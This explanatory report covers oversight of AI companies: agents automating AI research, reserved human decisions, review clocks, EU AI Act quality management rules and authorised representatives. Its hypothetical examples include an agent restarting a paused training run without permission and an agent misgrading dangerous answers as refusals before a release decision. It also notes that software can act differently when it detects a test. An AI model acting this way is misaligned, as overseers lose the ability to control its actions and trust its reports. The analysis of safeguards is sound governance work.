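Agents have already taken over some research decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their work was scored by how much it closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative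 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. The company's best model in November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. The comparison favours AI, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong and used Claude as the judge. The results are stronger evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgement than people.

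If AI agents choose the experiments, an executive who still makes the final decision may have less to decide. An agent could spend months on one model design and never test another, leaving the executive to approve or reject the only option supported by evidence.

### Reporting reserved decisions and breaches

*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence about the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to follow a common reporting standard instead. Each company would disclose which critical decisions it reserves for people, how it ensures that those people form their own judgement, and any reserved decision that an agent made anyway. Independent or government assessors would check the reports.

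For example, Halden might require human approval for large training runs, internal deployment and any weakening of its monitoring. If an agent restarted a paused training run without permission, Halden would have to report it, even if an engineer noticed within an hour and no harm followed. The company would also disclose how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking, because an agent with enough of it could shape the company's research without making any decision that requires human approval.

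There is some precedent for reporting breaches. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, and OpenAI published six reports with it. But the framework is voluntary, and a company can only report what it has noticed. A developer with poor monitoring might report no breaches and so seem safer than one that looked carefully.

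Pistillo and colleagues accept that no single measure can reliably capture how far handoff has gone, and that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. They also accept that a formal human decision may only ratify what an agent proposed, so they would add tests with planted flaws. Their employer, Apollo Research, is one of the outside assessors that work inside OpenAI, so it could gain from a rule requiring more independent assessment. Even so, there is a gap in public information, and a company could easily publish a list of reserved decisions.

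### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish two numbers for every new generation of its models. One is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time to check, or how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review it had defined in advance. The review would cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

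They use the clocks to warn of what they call review debt, which a company builds up when it trains or deploys a new generation before it has properly assessed the problems it found in the last one. They do not claim that checking must take less time than building, or that a company loses control when the two times are equal.

Suppose Halden begins training each new model as soon as the previous one is ready, and has a separate team to review each model.

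| Model | Training begins | Ready for release | Time to build | Review ends | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Week 0 | Week 24 | 24 weeks | Week 30 | 6 weeks |
| Second | Week 24 | Week 36 | 12 weeks | Week 44 | 8 weeks |
| Third | Week 36 | Week 42 | 6 weeks | Week 52 | 10 weeks |

The third model is ready two weeks before the review of the second ends. But the debt began earlier, before the numbers looked worrying. Halden started training the second model with six weeks left in the review of the first, so the second model could have inherited a fault that the reviewers had not yet found. The ratio of the two numbers would not have shown this, so Halden would need to publish the dates as well.

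Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore pair the clocks with a completion rule, which specifies in advance what a company must finish before its next consequential step. Halden might require that no training run begin until reviewers have finished with the previous model and a named person has accepted any remaining uncertainty in writing. Waiting for the review would take up a fifth of the first model's 30-week cycle of building and checking, but 10 weeks, or more than three-fifths, of the third model's 16-week cycle. The rule would thus slow the company most when building was fastest, which is when the company would most need the rule and find it hardest to keep.

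OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar. According to Kaplan, companies would adopt common limits on their models' progress, and each would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a model could become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on loss alone.

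Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the hardest questions. They add that neither number proves a model is safe, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was. The completion rule still leaves room for discretion, because somebody has to write it and judge whether the company has met it. They want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks, but until one exists the company would have to time itself. A binding rule would put the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage, so for now they ask companies only to publish the numbers and the rule.

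### Approval in name only, or a few decisions done well

Pistillo and colleagues describe several ways human approval could remain in place but become nominal. People might see only what AI reviewers pass on, and even that might be too much to read. As agents take on more abstract work, people may also lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. Anthropic has acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. An executive at a company in this position could sign every critical decision without having any real influence on them.

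A more hopeful view is that people can hand most of the work to AI and still keep control, as long as they concentrate on a few decisions and use AI to help with the checking. AI can find faults that people miss. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's automated code reviewer, when run on past changes, would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. It also describes one possible future in which AI does most of AI development but people still set research directions and judge the results.

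Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of agents to cover the work between large decisions. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions its purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The owner would approve the agent's instructions rather than each action. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. If each needed renewal every 30 days, people would have to renew about 1,000 a day, and many renewals would become automatic. Registering whole projects would be more manageable, though less precise.

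The hopeful view is more convincing for decisions than for monitoring, because the evidence for one decision is small enough for people to test. Suppose an agent at Halden grades a model's answers to 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and reports that the model complied with 8, or 0.8 per cent, well under the limit of 2 per cent. The agent has wrongly counted another 50 answers as refusals, so the true rate is 5.8 per cent. Before Mara Lind decides on the release, two people who had no part in the test read 60 of the reported refusals, chosen at random. About 5 per cent of the reported refusals were misgraded, so the sample has around a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

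Reading sixty answers might take an afternoon and could change the decision, though the same effort would be almost useless for finding one dangerous transcript among 50 million. This check would work only if the readers chose the sample themselves and could recognise a dangerous answer. It would also miss a fault in the requests. If the agent had written 1,000 easy ones, every grade could be correct and the result would still mislead Lind, so someone at Halden would have to write some of the requests without the agent's help.

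## What does a quality management system require, and does it work?

Somebody at Halden has to reread the sixty answers, write the extra requests, and do both again for the next model. A quality management system is meant to ensure that this happens. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to have one from December 2027. Evidence from other industries suggests that quality management systems do some good, at least in companies that choose to adopt them, but a dishonest company can pass its audits for years.

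### Plan, do, check, correct

Most quality management systems repeat a four-step cycle called plan-do-check-act. The company decides what its product must achieve and how to get there, does the work, checks the result against the plan, and corrects what went wrong, which sometimes includes the plan itself. For example, if Halden's testers keep finding that a hundred requests are too few, the company should change its rule about sample size as well as repeat the test.

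Quality managers call any failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The October 2025 draft of a European standard for AI, which appears in the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) page *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses the same definition. A failed test is a nonconformity, and so is a required test that nobody ran. A corrective action removes the cause of a nonconformity so that it does not happen again. Halden trained its model further until it passed the cyberattack test, but full corrective action would also have required finding out why the safety training had neglected languages other than English and changing whatever had allowed that.

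The idea spread through ISO 9001, a standard for organizations of any kind that the International Organization for Standardization first published in 1987. A company that follows it can hire an outside auditor to certify its system. The certificate covers how the company works rather than how good its product is, so critics say that a company making a useless product could still get one. ISO 13485, first published in 1996, is a stricter standard for medical devices. It keeps much of ISO 9001's structure but puts meeting legal requirements ahead of satisfying customers, and regulators in Europe and the United States now build on it.

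The CEN draft standard for the AI Act defines quality as compliance with the legal requirements on providers, and notes that ISO 9001's concept also includes what customers expect. Under this definition, software that its users hate could count as high quality, and a harm that no law mentions would not count as a defect.

### The thirteen elements of Article 17

Article 17 of the Act requires a provider's quality management system to cover thirteen things, lettered (a) to (m), with written policies, procedures and instructions for them. The current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, under *Article 17*. The table groups the thirteen by stage of the product's life, with hiring software as the example.

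| Stage | Elements of Article 17 | What a maker of hiring software might have |
|---|---|---|
| Before work begins | (a) a strategy for complying with the law, including how to manage later changes; (e) the technical standards to apply, and what to do where they leave gaps | A list of the Act's requirements, with the standard or method that will meet each one |
| Design and development | (b) design, design control and verification; (c) development, quality control and quality assurance | A rule that a second engineer reviews any change to how the software ranks people |
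| Testing | (d) tests before, during and after development, and how often to run them | A fairness test before each update and every three months in between |
| Data | (f) collecting, labelling, filtering, storing and otherwise handling data | A record of which employers' past hiring decisions went into the training data |
| Risk | (g) the risk management system that Article 9 requires | A list of ways the software could harm applicants, and the measures against each |
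| After sale | (h) monitoring the system in use; (i) reporting serious incidents; (j) communicating with authorities, customers and others | A regular check of customers' shortlists, and someone on call to contact the regulator |
| Throughout | (k) record-keeping; (l) resources, including security of supply; (m) an accountability framework | An archive, a second supplier for the underlying model, and a chart of who is responsible for what |

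Several of these elements also affect the research and development that Article 2(8) otherwise exempts. A provider that wants to sell a system must have documented procedures for its design, testing and training data, and the records are hard to reconstruct afterwards. A company that thinks it might later sell a product for a high-risk use therefore has good reason to keep records while the product is still experimental.

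Incident reporting has the tightest deadlines. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the definition of a serious incident also includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider might have to report that its hiring software had unlawfully screened out women.

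### Who is responsible for what

Point (m), which bears most directly on accountability, requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for every element on the list. Before anything goes wrong, a maker of hiring software, for example, must write down who is responsible for the training data, who decides whether a test is good enough and who reports an incident. This is close to Thompson's advice to name overseers in advance. A regulator investigating a failure can ask for this record and start with the people named in it.

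The wording of point (m) leaves the provider much freedom, though. It does not mention names, so a chart of job titles would probably do. The person responsible for testing need not have the authority to stop a release, and their bonus may depend on the release going ahead. A company could make a junior engineer responsible for the training data without giving them a budget to improve it.

A provider that breaches Article 17 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The company pays the fine. The people named on the chart have to explain themselves to their employer, which may want to keep their explanation from the regulator as much as they do.

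### Small firms, banks and medical devices

A provider may build its quality system in proportion to its size. This applies particularly to small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and since July 2026 also to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750. A start-up of six people might keep its data, testing and incident procedures in one shared folder, where a large company would have a department for each. The start-up can simplify its procedures, but it must still reach the level of rigour and protection that the Act requires, so it must run as many tests as it takes to show that its software does not discriminate. In a firm that small, the person who writes a procedure will often also be the one who checks it, and no rule on proportionality can solve that problem.

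Banks and other financial institutions that already follow EU rules on internal governance do not need to build a separate quality management system. If a bank develops its own credit-scoring software, following those rules counts as following Article 17 of the AI Act, except that the bank must still set up the risk management, monitoring in use and incident reporting that the Act requires. Its existing governance rules are enough for the accountability framework.

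A manufacturer of medical devices can add the Article 17 elements to the quality system it already has. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission must also decide by August 2027 for which regulated products it will limit Article 17 and certain other duties because existing safety law protects people at least as well. These measures may save providers only a modest amount of work. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, says that the Act adds AI-specific requirements to those in sectoral laws and that providers will need more resources to meet them.

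### General-purpose models

Article 17 binds the providers of high-risk systems. It does not bind developers of general-purpose models as such, however capable those models are. Anthropic and OpenAI do not need an Article 17 system to sell a chatbot in Europe, but if either sold software for ranking job applicants under its own name, it would need one for that product. (General-purpose models have their own rules, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, from oversight to assurance, according to European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).)

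The article can still affect a model developer through its customers. Under the draft standard, as CMS reads it, a provider must evaluate and monitor its suppliers, on site if necessary. A firm that builds hiring software on Halden's model should therefore ask how Halden tests the model and how much notice it gives of changes. But a small software firm is in a poor position to demand answers from a supplier the size of OpenAI, so it may have to test each new version of the model itself.

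### What EN 18286 adds

Article 17 lists what a quality system must cover but hardly explains how to set one up. The European standard EN 18286 provides that guidance. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, and BSI, the British national standards body, announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations behind the standard, present it as a practical framework for showing compliance.

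The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof. Authorities can still investigate a company, but they have to show what is wrong with its system instead of waiting for the company to prove that it is right. A standard without this citation has no special status, and adamleonsmith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt one that was blank or plain wrong.

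The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act that was ready in October 2026. Standards on subjects such as risk management, data and accuracy were still in development. A maker of hiring software can therefore be presumed to manage its tests properly, but its software can't yet be presumed to pass the right tests. In the meantime, the maker can choose its own methods if it records why they are adequate.

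The duties themselves were also delayed, partly because the standards were late. The Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 17 now applies from the same dates as Articles 14 and 26: 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of Annex III systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026.

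#### What top management has to do

The 2025 draft of EN 18286 gives a fair idea of what the standard requires of top management, though the final version changed some terms and clause numbers. According to CMS, top management's main duties are to set the quality policy, provide the money and people, and build the requirements into the company's ordinary processes. It must also assign roles and authority and tell staff about them. The company must hold management reviews that consider complaints, audits, performance and past corrective actions, and must record any resulting changes to its resources or processes.

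The CEN draft's definition of top management weakens these duties. If a quality system covers only part of an organisation, the people who run that part count as top management. A large technology company with a system just for its hiring software could meet the standard by having the head of a small division carry out these duties, and the chief executive would never have to attend a review.

#### The difference from ISO/IEC 42001

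Some AI companies already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 has a good deal in common with EN 18286, and the draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches their clauses. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI in general and lets it set many of its own objectives, while EN 18286 is about whether each AI system complies with EU law. CMS notes that EN 18286 adds requirements on incident reports, monitoring after sale and technical documentation. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has done some of the work Article 17 requires, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

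Following EN 18286 now brings a legal advantage, so it matters who wrote it. The committee's experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how such standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Job applicants also have a stake in the wording, but are unlikely to have had a representative at the meetings.

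### One corrective action at Halden

Suppose Halden builds its model into software that ranks job applicants, and sells that software in Europe under its own name. That makes Halden the provider of a high-risk system. Its quality rules require a fairness test before every update. Testers submit 2,000 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair mentions an 18-month break to care for a child. To pass, the software must shortlist the two groups at rates no more than 2 percentage points apart. The latest update shortlists 30 per cent of the CVs without a break and 22.5 per cent of those with one.

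Petra Nowak, the tester, records a nonconformity, which stops the update. Halden first has to contain the fault, so it runs the same test on the version customers are using. That version passes, with a difference of 1.1 points, so Halden leaves it in place. If it had failed too, the Act would have required Halden to fix, disable, withdraw or recall it, and to tell its customers.

An engineer then looks for the cause. The update had started giving the software each applicant's longest gap between jobs, because a customer wanted to spot people whose technical skills might be out of date. The change reached the final test because Halden's procedure requires an early fairness test only for "major" changes. The product team decides which changes are major, and it had called this one minor because it took eleven lines of code. The team also has a target for the number of updates it ships. The engineer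 records the procedure as the root cause. Under point (m), Halden must already have written down who is responsible for that procedure, so the investigation cannot end by blaming the procedure alone.

Halden fixes this update by removing the new information from the software and retraining it. To help prevent the same problem in later updates, it also changes the procedure so that adding any new information about applicants counts as a major change, however little code it involves.

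Nowak's team repeats the test with 2,000 new pairs, in case the engineers have tuned the software to the old ones. The software now treats both CVs alike in 1,902 pairs. In 58 pairs it shortlists only the CV without a break, and in 40 only the CV with one. The difference is 18 out of 2,000, or 0.9 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.5 points, which is roughly the square root of 98 (the number of pairs in which the two CVs fared differently) divided by 2,000. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.9 points. The top of that range is just within the limit, and Halden releases the update.

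Three months later, an internal auditor checks 20 recent changes to see whether the new procedure is working. Nineteen had the right test, and the auditor records the twentieth as another nonconformity. At the next management review, Halden's executives learn that this was the third corrective action in a year to involve how the product team classifies changes. They give the testers responsibility for classifying changes and fund one more tester. Someone dealing with only one of the failures probably wouldn't have seen the pattern or had the authority to act on it.

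### Do certified systems improve results?

BSI, which sells certification, expects EN 18286 to support greater consistency and clearer accountability. No provider has used the standard long enough to test that prediction, so the evidence has to come from older standards.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), the economists David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business afterwards. Among the survivors, the adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

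These results are encouraging for a company deciding whether to seek a certificate, but they are less useful to a regulator because none of them measures whether the product improved. Large customers often buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could increase sales even if nothing changed inside the factory.

The study also has a selection problem, since companies choose whether to seek certification. Matching can make the two groups alike in size and industry, but it can't ensure they are alike in ways the researchers have no data on. For example, a company may have a new manager who applies for a certificate but would have repaired the machines without it.

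Research on workplace safety is more relevant to AI because it measures harm. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, used injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study workplaces certified to the safety standard OHSAS 18001. These workplaces already had fewer injuries than others before certification. Afterwards, their injury and illness cases fell by about a further 20 per cent relative to comparable workplaces.

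An example with invented figures shows why the difference between the two findings matters. Suppose workplaces that seek a certificate start with 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and other workplaces start with 5. If certification cuts injuries by a fifth, certified workplaces will have 3.2, which is 36 per cent fewer than the 5 at uncertified workplaces. A customer who only compared certified and uncertified suppliers would credit the certificate with nearly twice its real effect.

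Robson and colleagues (2007) were more cautious in an earlier review. They found few studies, and although most reported favourable results, their methods were generally weak. The reviewers concluded that they could not recommend for or against safety management systems, whether voluntary or required by law.

It is hard to say how far the 20 per cent would carry over to Article 17. The workplaces in the study had volunteered, and presumably wanted their systems to work. A company that builds one only because the law requires it may benefit less, although it may also have worse habits and so more to gain. Faults in hiring software are also less likely to be reported. A worker with a broken wrist knows about it and will probably report it, whereas an applicant whom software has ranked 200th usually has no idea why. A provider of hiring software therefore depends much more than a factory does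 on looking for faults itself, because complaints will reveal few of them.

### How PIP passed its audits

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company that made breast implants. From 1997 the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland assessed its quality system, and this assessment allowed PIP to sell its implants throughout Europe. In March 2010 French inspectors found that the company had been filling many of them with a cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for implants. By then around 300,000 women in about 65 countries had received PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found that they were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

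According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. But it announced every visit in advance, and it neither inspected PIP's business records nor had the implants themselves examined. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came and showed them documents for the approved kind. If someone had compared the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold, the fraud might have come out years earlier.

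The Court decided that EU law had not generally required certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. French appeal judges nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices still requires quality systems, but certifiers must now carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. Each manufacturer must also name a person responsible for regulatory compliance.

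Most providers under Article 17 will not face even the kind of audit that PIP deceived. For hiring, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside assessors check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that often need outside assessment anyway. Otherwise, the first outsider to read a provider's quality records may be an official investigating a problem that has already occurred.

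### The charge of paperwork

The PIP case is the best argument for people who think that quality systems are mostly paperwork. Reading a procedure tells an auditor only that it exists. Staff can fill in the forms without doing the work, and a company with something to hide has good reason to keep its files in order. AI probably makes this worse, since an agent can draft a plausible risk assessment in minutes for a product it has never tested.

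Defenders can reply that quality systems are meant to catch mistakes, whereas PIP was a crime. Halden's product team wasn't trying to deceive anyone. They thought a change was minor because it was short, and the quality system caught the consequences before they harmed any applicant. Mistakes like this must be much more common than frauds on the scale of PIP. Written records also make some lies harder to sustain. To pretend a test took place, someone has to invent a date, a tester and a result, each of which an investigator can check against other evidence.

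The reply is mostly right, and the fall in injuries after certification supports it. But even on that view, a quality system works only as well as the company wants it to, and a certificate doesn't show outsiders how committed the company is. It therefore seems right to require quality systems but not to accept one as proof that a product is safe, so a regulator also has to test the product.

This should be easier with software than with implants. A national authority could open an ordinary customer account at Halden without identifying itself and submit its own 2,000 pairs of CVs. It would have to make the CVs realistic and spread them over several accounts, because software can behave differently when it recognises a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did until 2015. If the authority found a gap of 7 points where Halden's file recorded 0.9, it could use the chart that point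 (m) requires to decide whom to question first.

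## What does an authorised representative do for a foreign developer?

Suppose everyone on Halden's chart works in California. A European authority can write to them, but it cannot enter their office and may struggle to collect a fine. Many laws, including the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, therefore require a foreign company to appoint an authorised representative inside the territory. This gives the regulator a local address and someone who has to reply, but the representative does not run the company and cannot order it to hold back a model.

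### Out of reach

Clearview AI, an American company, sells face recognition built on photographs it collected from the internet. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million, noting that earlier fines from other European regulators did not seem to have changed its conduct. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable.

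A representative would have given the Dutch authority someone to write to, but probably no assets to seize. The EU has more power over developers that want European customers. Friedl, in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that authorities can restrict or prohibit a system or model whose developer has not appointed a representative. They can also fine the developer, up to the same maximum as for a breach of Article 17. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

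### The mandate under Articles 54 and 22

Article 54 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider based outside the EU must appoint its representative in writing before it places a model on the EU market. This written mandate must empower the representative to do four things:

1. Verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations for the model. For a model with "systemic risk", meaning one that could cause harm on a large scale, these include safety testing.
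2. Keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market.
3. Give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, whatever it needs to check compliance, if it makes a reasoned request.
4. Cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, even if another company has built the model into its own product.

The article requires the representative only to verify compliance, although a summary on the same website describes the representative as responsible for ensuring that the model meets EU rules. Verification still involves more than confirming that a file exists, and Friedl points out that it may require access to a wide range of internal documents. The provider must enable the representative to do its work, and the AI Office may contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it.

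Article 22 sets similar rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, but the representative's check is narrower. The representative confirms that the provider has drawn up the documentation, carried out the required assessment and signed a declaration that the system complies with the law. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, do not apply yet.

Under both articles, a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the authorities why. For a general-purpose model, the representative must tell the AI Office.

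Article 54 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights and information about their architecture and use are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A Canadian university that publishes a small language model therefore needs no representative, but a Chinese company that publishes the weights of a very large one does. If the company's representative resigned after the release, the resignation could not stop the weights from spreading.

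### What the representative risks

The Commission's power to fine over general-purpose models comes from Article 101, which mentions only providers. A representative that ignored a developer's breaches of the rules for these models might lose its reputation, but does not seem to risk a fine under the Act. Friedl writes that authorities can fine representatives as well as providers, but cites Article 99(4)(b), which concerns the duties in Article 22.

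The representative of a foreign medical device manufacturer has much more to lose. Under Article 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, if the manufacturer has not met its obligations, the representative is jointly and severally liable for defective devices. An injured patient could claim the full compensation from the representative, who would then try to recover it from the manufacturer. This liability gives the representative a good reason to read the manufacturer's file carefully and to refuse some clients.

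The AI Act has no equivalent, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap. It treats software as a product, and people harmed by a defective product from outside the EU can claim compensation from the manufacturer's authorised representative. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not discrimination, so it could help a patient harmed by a diagnostic system, but not a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software.

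### South Korea's domestic representative

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies with no address or office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists four criteria, any one of which triggers this requirement. The dollar figures come from the US Commercial Service's guide *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

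- The company had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year.
- It averaged at least a million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- It has been fined for disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend or correct something.

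Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law* predicts that the rule will apply to only a few foreign firms, such as Google and OpenAI, and reports that they are already complaining. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that revenue and user numbers should not trigger stricter oversight of foreign firms. The objection is reasonable, because a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small foreign laboratory could train a very capable model and need no Korean representative. But a regulator can check revenue far more easily than a model's abilities.

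The representative has three tasks, which Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) also lists. It submits the results of the safety measures the law requires for the largest models, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact" (roughly the Korean counterpart of high-risk), and supports the safety measures for high-impact systems. According to 이, this support includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The representative may be a person or a firm and need not be Korean, but must have an address or office in Korea. The company must give the representative's contact details to the ministry and publish them on its website.

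If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the law treats the breach as the developer's own. The developer therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming its representative, but the representative also faces less legal risk than a medical device representative does in Europe.

South Korea's fines for failing to appoint a representative are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the maximum as 30 million won, or about $21,000. The Act's implementing decree sets the actual fine at 20 million won, whether it is the company's first breach or its third, and 이 concludes that companies cannot count on a light penalty for a first offence. But for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the fine is 0.002 per cent of revenue, and the EU's maximum would be more than a thousand times as high.

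The ministry is unlikely to impose even that fine yet, because it is deferring most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. A ministry official told Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, that the obligation still applies while the penalties are deferred.

### The GDPR's representative

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has required representatives since 2018. Under its Article 27, most companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, or monitor their behaviour, must appoint one. The representative must be in a country where some of those people live, and individuals can contact it as well as regulators. It keeps a record of how the company uses personal data, but it does not have to check that the use is lawful. (It is a different role from the data protection officer, who monitors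 compliance on the company's behalf.)

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers representatives liable only for their own duties, not for the company's breaches. The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in 2021 in *Rondon v LexisNexis*, when a man tried to sue an American company's representative over a profile the company had compiled of him. However, regulators have enforced the duty to appoint a representative. In 2021 the Dutch authority announced a €525,000 fine against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses but had nobody in the EU to receive their removal requests.

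| Law | What the representative checks | Must it resign and report a breach? | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 54 (general-purpose models) | Documentation and the provider's other obligations | Yes | No fine specified for it |
| EU AI Act, Article 22 (high-risk systems) | Documentation, declaration and assessment | Yes | Fines |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Accuracy of documents on high-impact systems | No | The developer answers for its breaches |
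| GDPR | No general check | No | Liability for its own duties only |
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Documentation, declaration and assessment | Yes | Joint liability for defective devices |

### Who has appointed one

Anthropic was the first foreign developer to complete the Korean procedure. Son reports that the company named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and chose a legal executive at its headquarters to act in the role. That executive probably knows more about Anthropic's decisions than an outside law firm in Seoul would, but is less independent.

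In August 2026 Anthropic was still the only foreign developer to have completed its filing for a domestic representative, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had applied and was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not completed one. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delays and urge them to file.

The companies seem less worried about the size of the fine than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts or their position under international law, according to the official who spoke to Son. The official said they were also still working out how much authority a representative should have. ZDNet Korea reports that some companies already had working contacts with the ministry and saw no urgency, while others may be waiting for the law to change. A bill introduced in May would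 give preference to a company's Korean subsidiary as its representative and require a permanent point of contact.

The companies may also have thought that opening an office in Seoul released them from the duty, since Article 36 applies to businesses without one. But a ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it may still need a representative.

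Korea's privacy law shows what firmer enforcement can achieve. In September 2025 the privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries had appointed separate entities as their representatives. Asia Business Daily names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. The regulator told the companies to switch to their subsidiaries, and an amended law gave them until 2 April 2026. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April.

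From 21 January 2027, Korean consumer law will also require foreign online businesses to have a representative. The Fair Trade Commission explained the rule to OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu at a meeting in October, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI could then need a representative under three Korean laws, though it might be able to use the same firm for all three.

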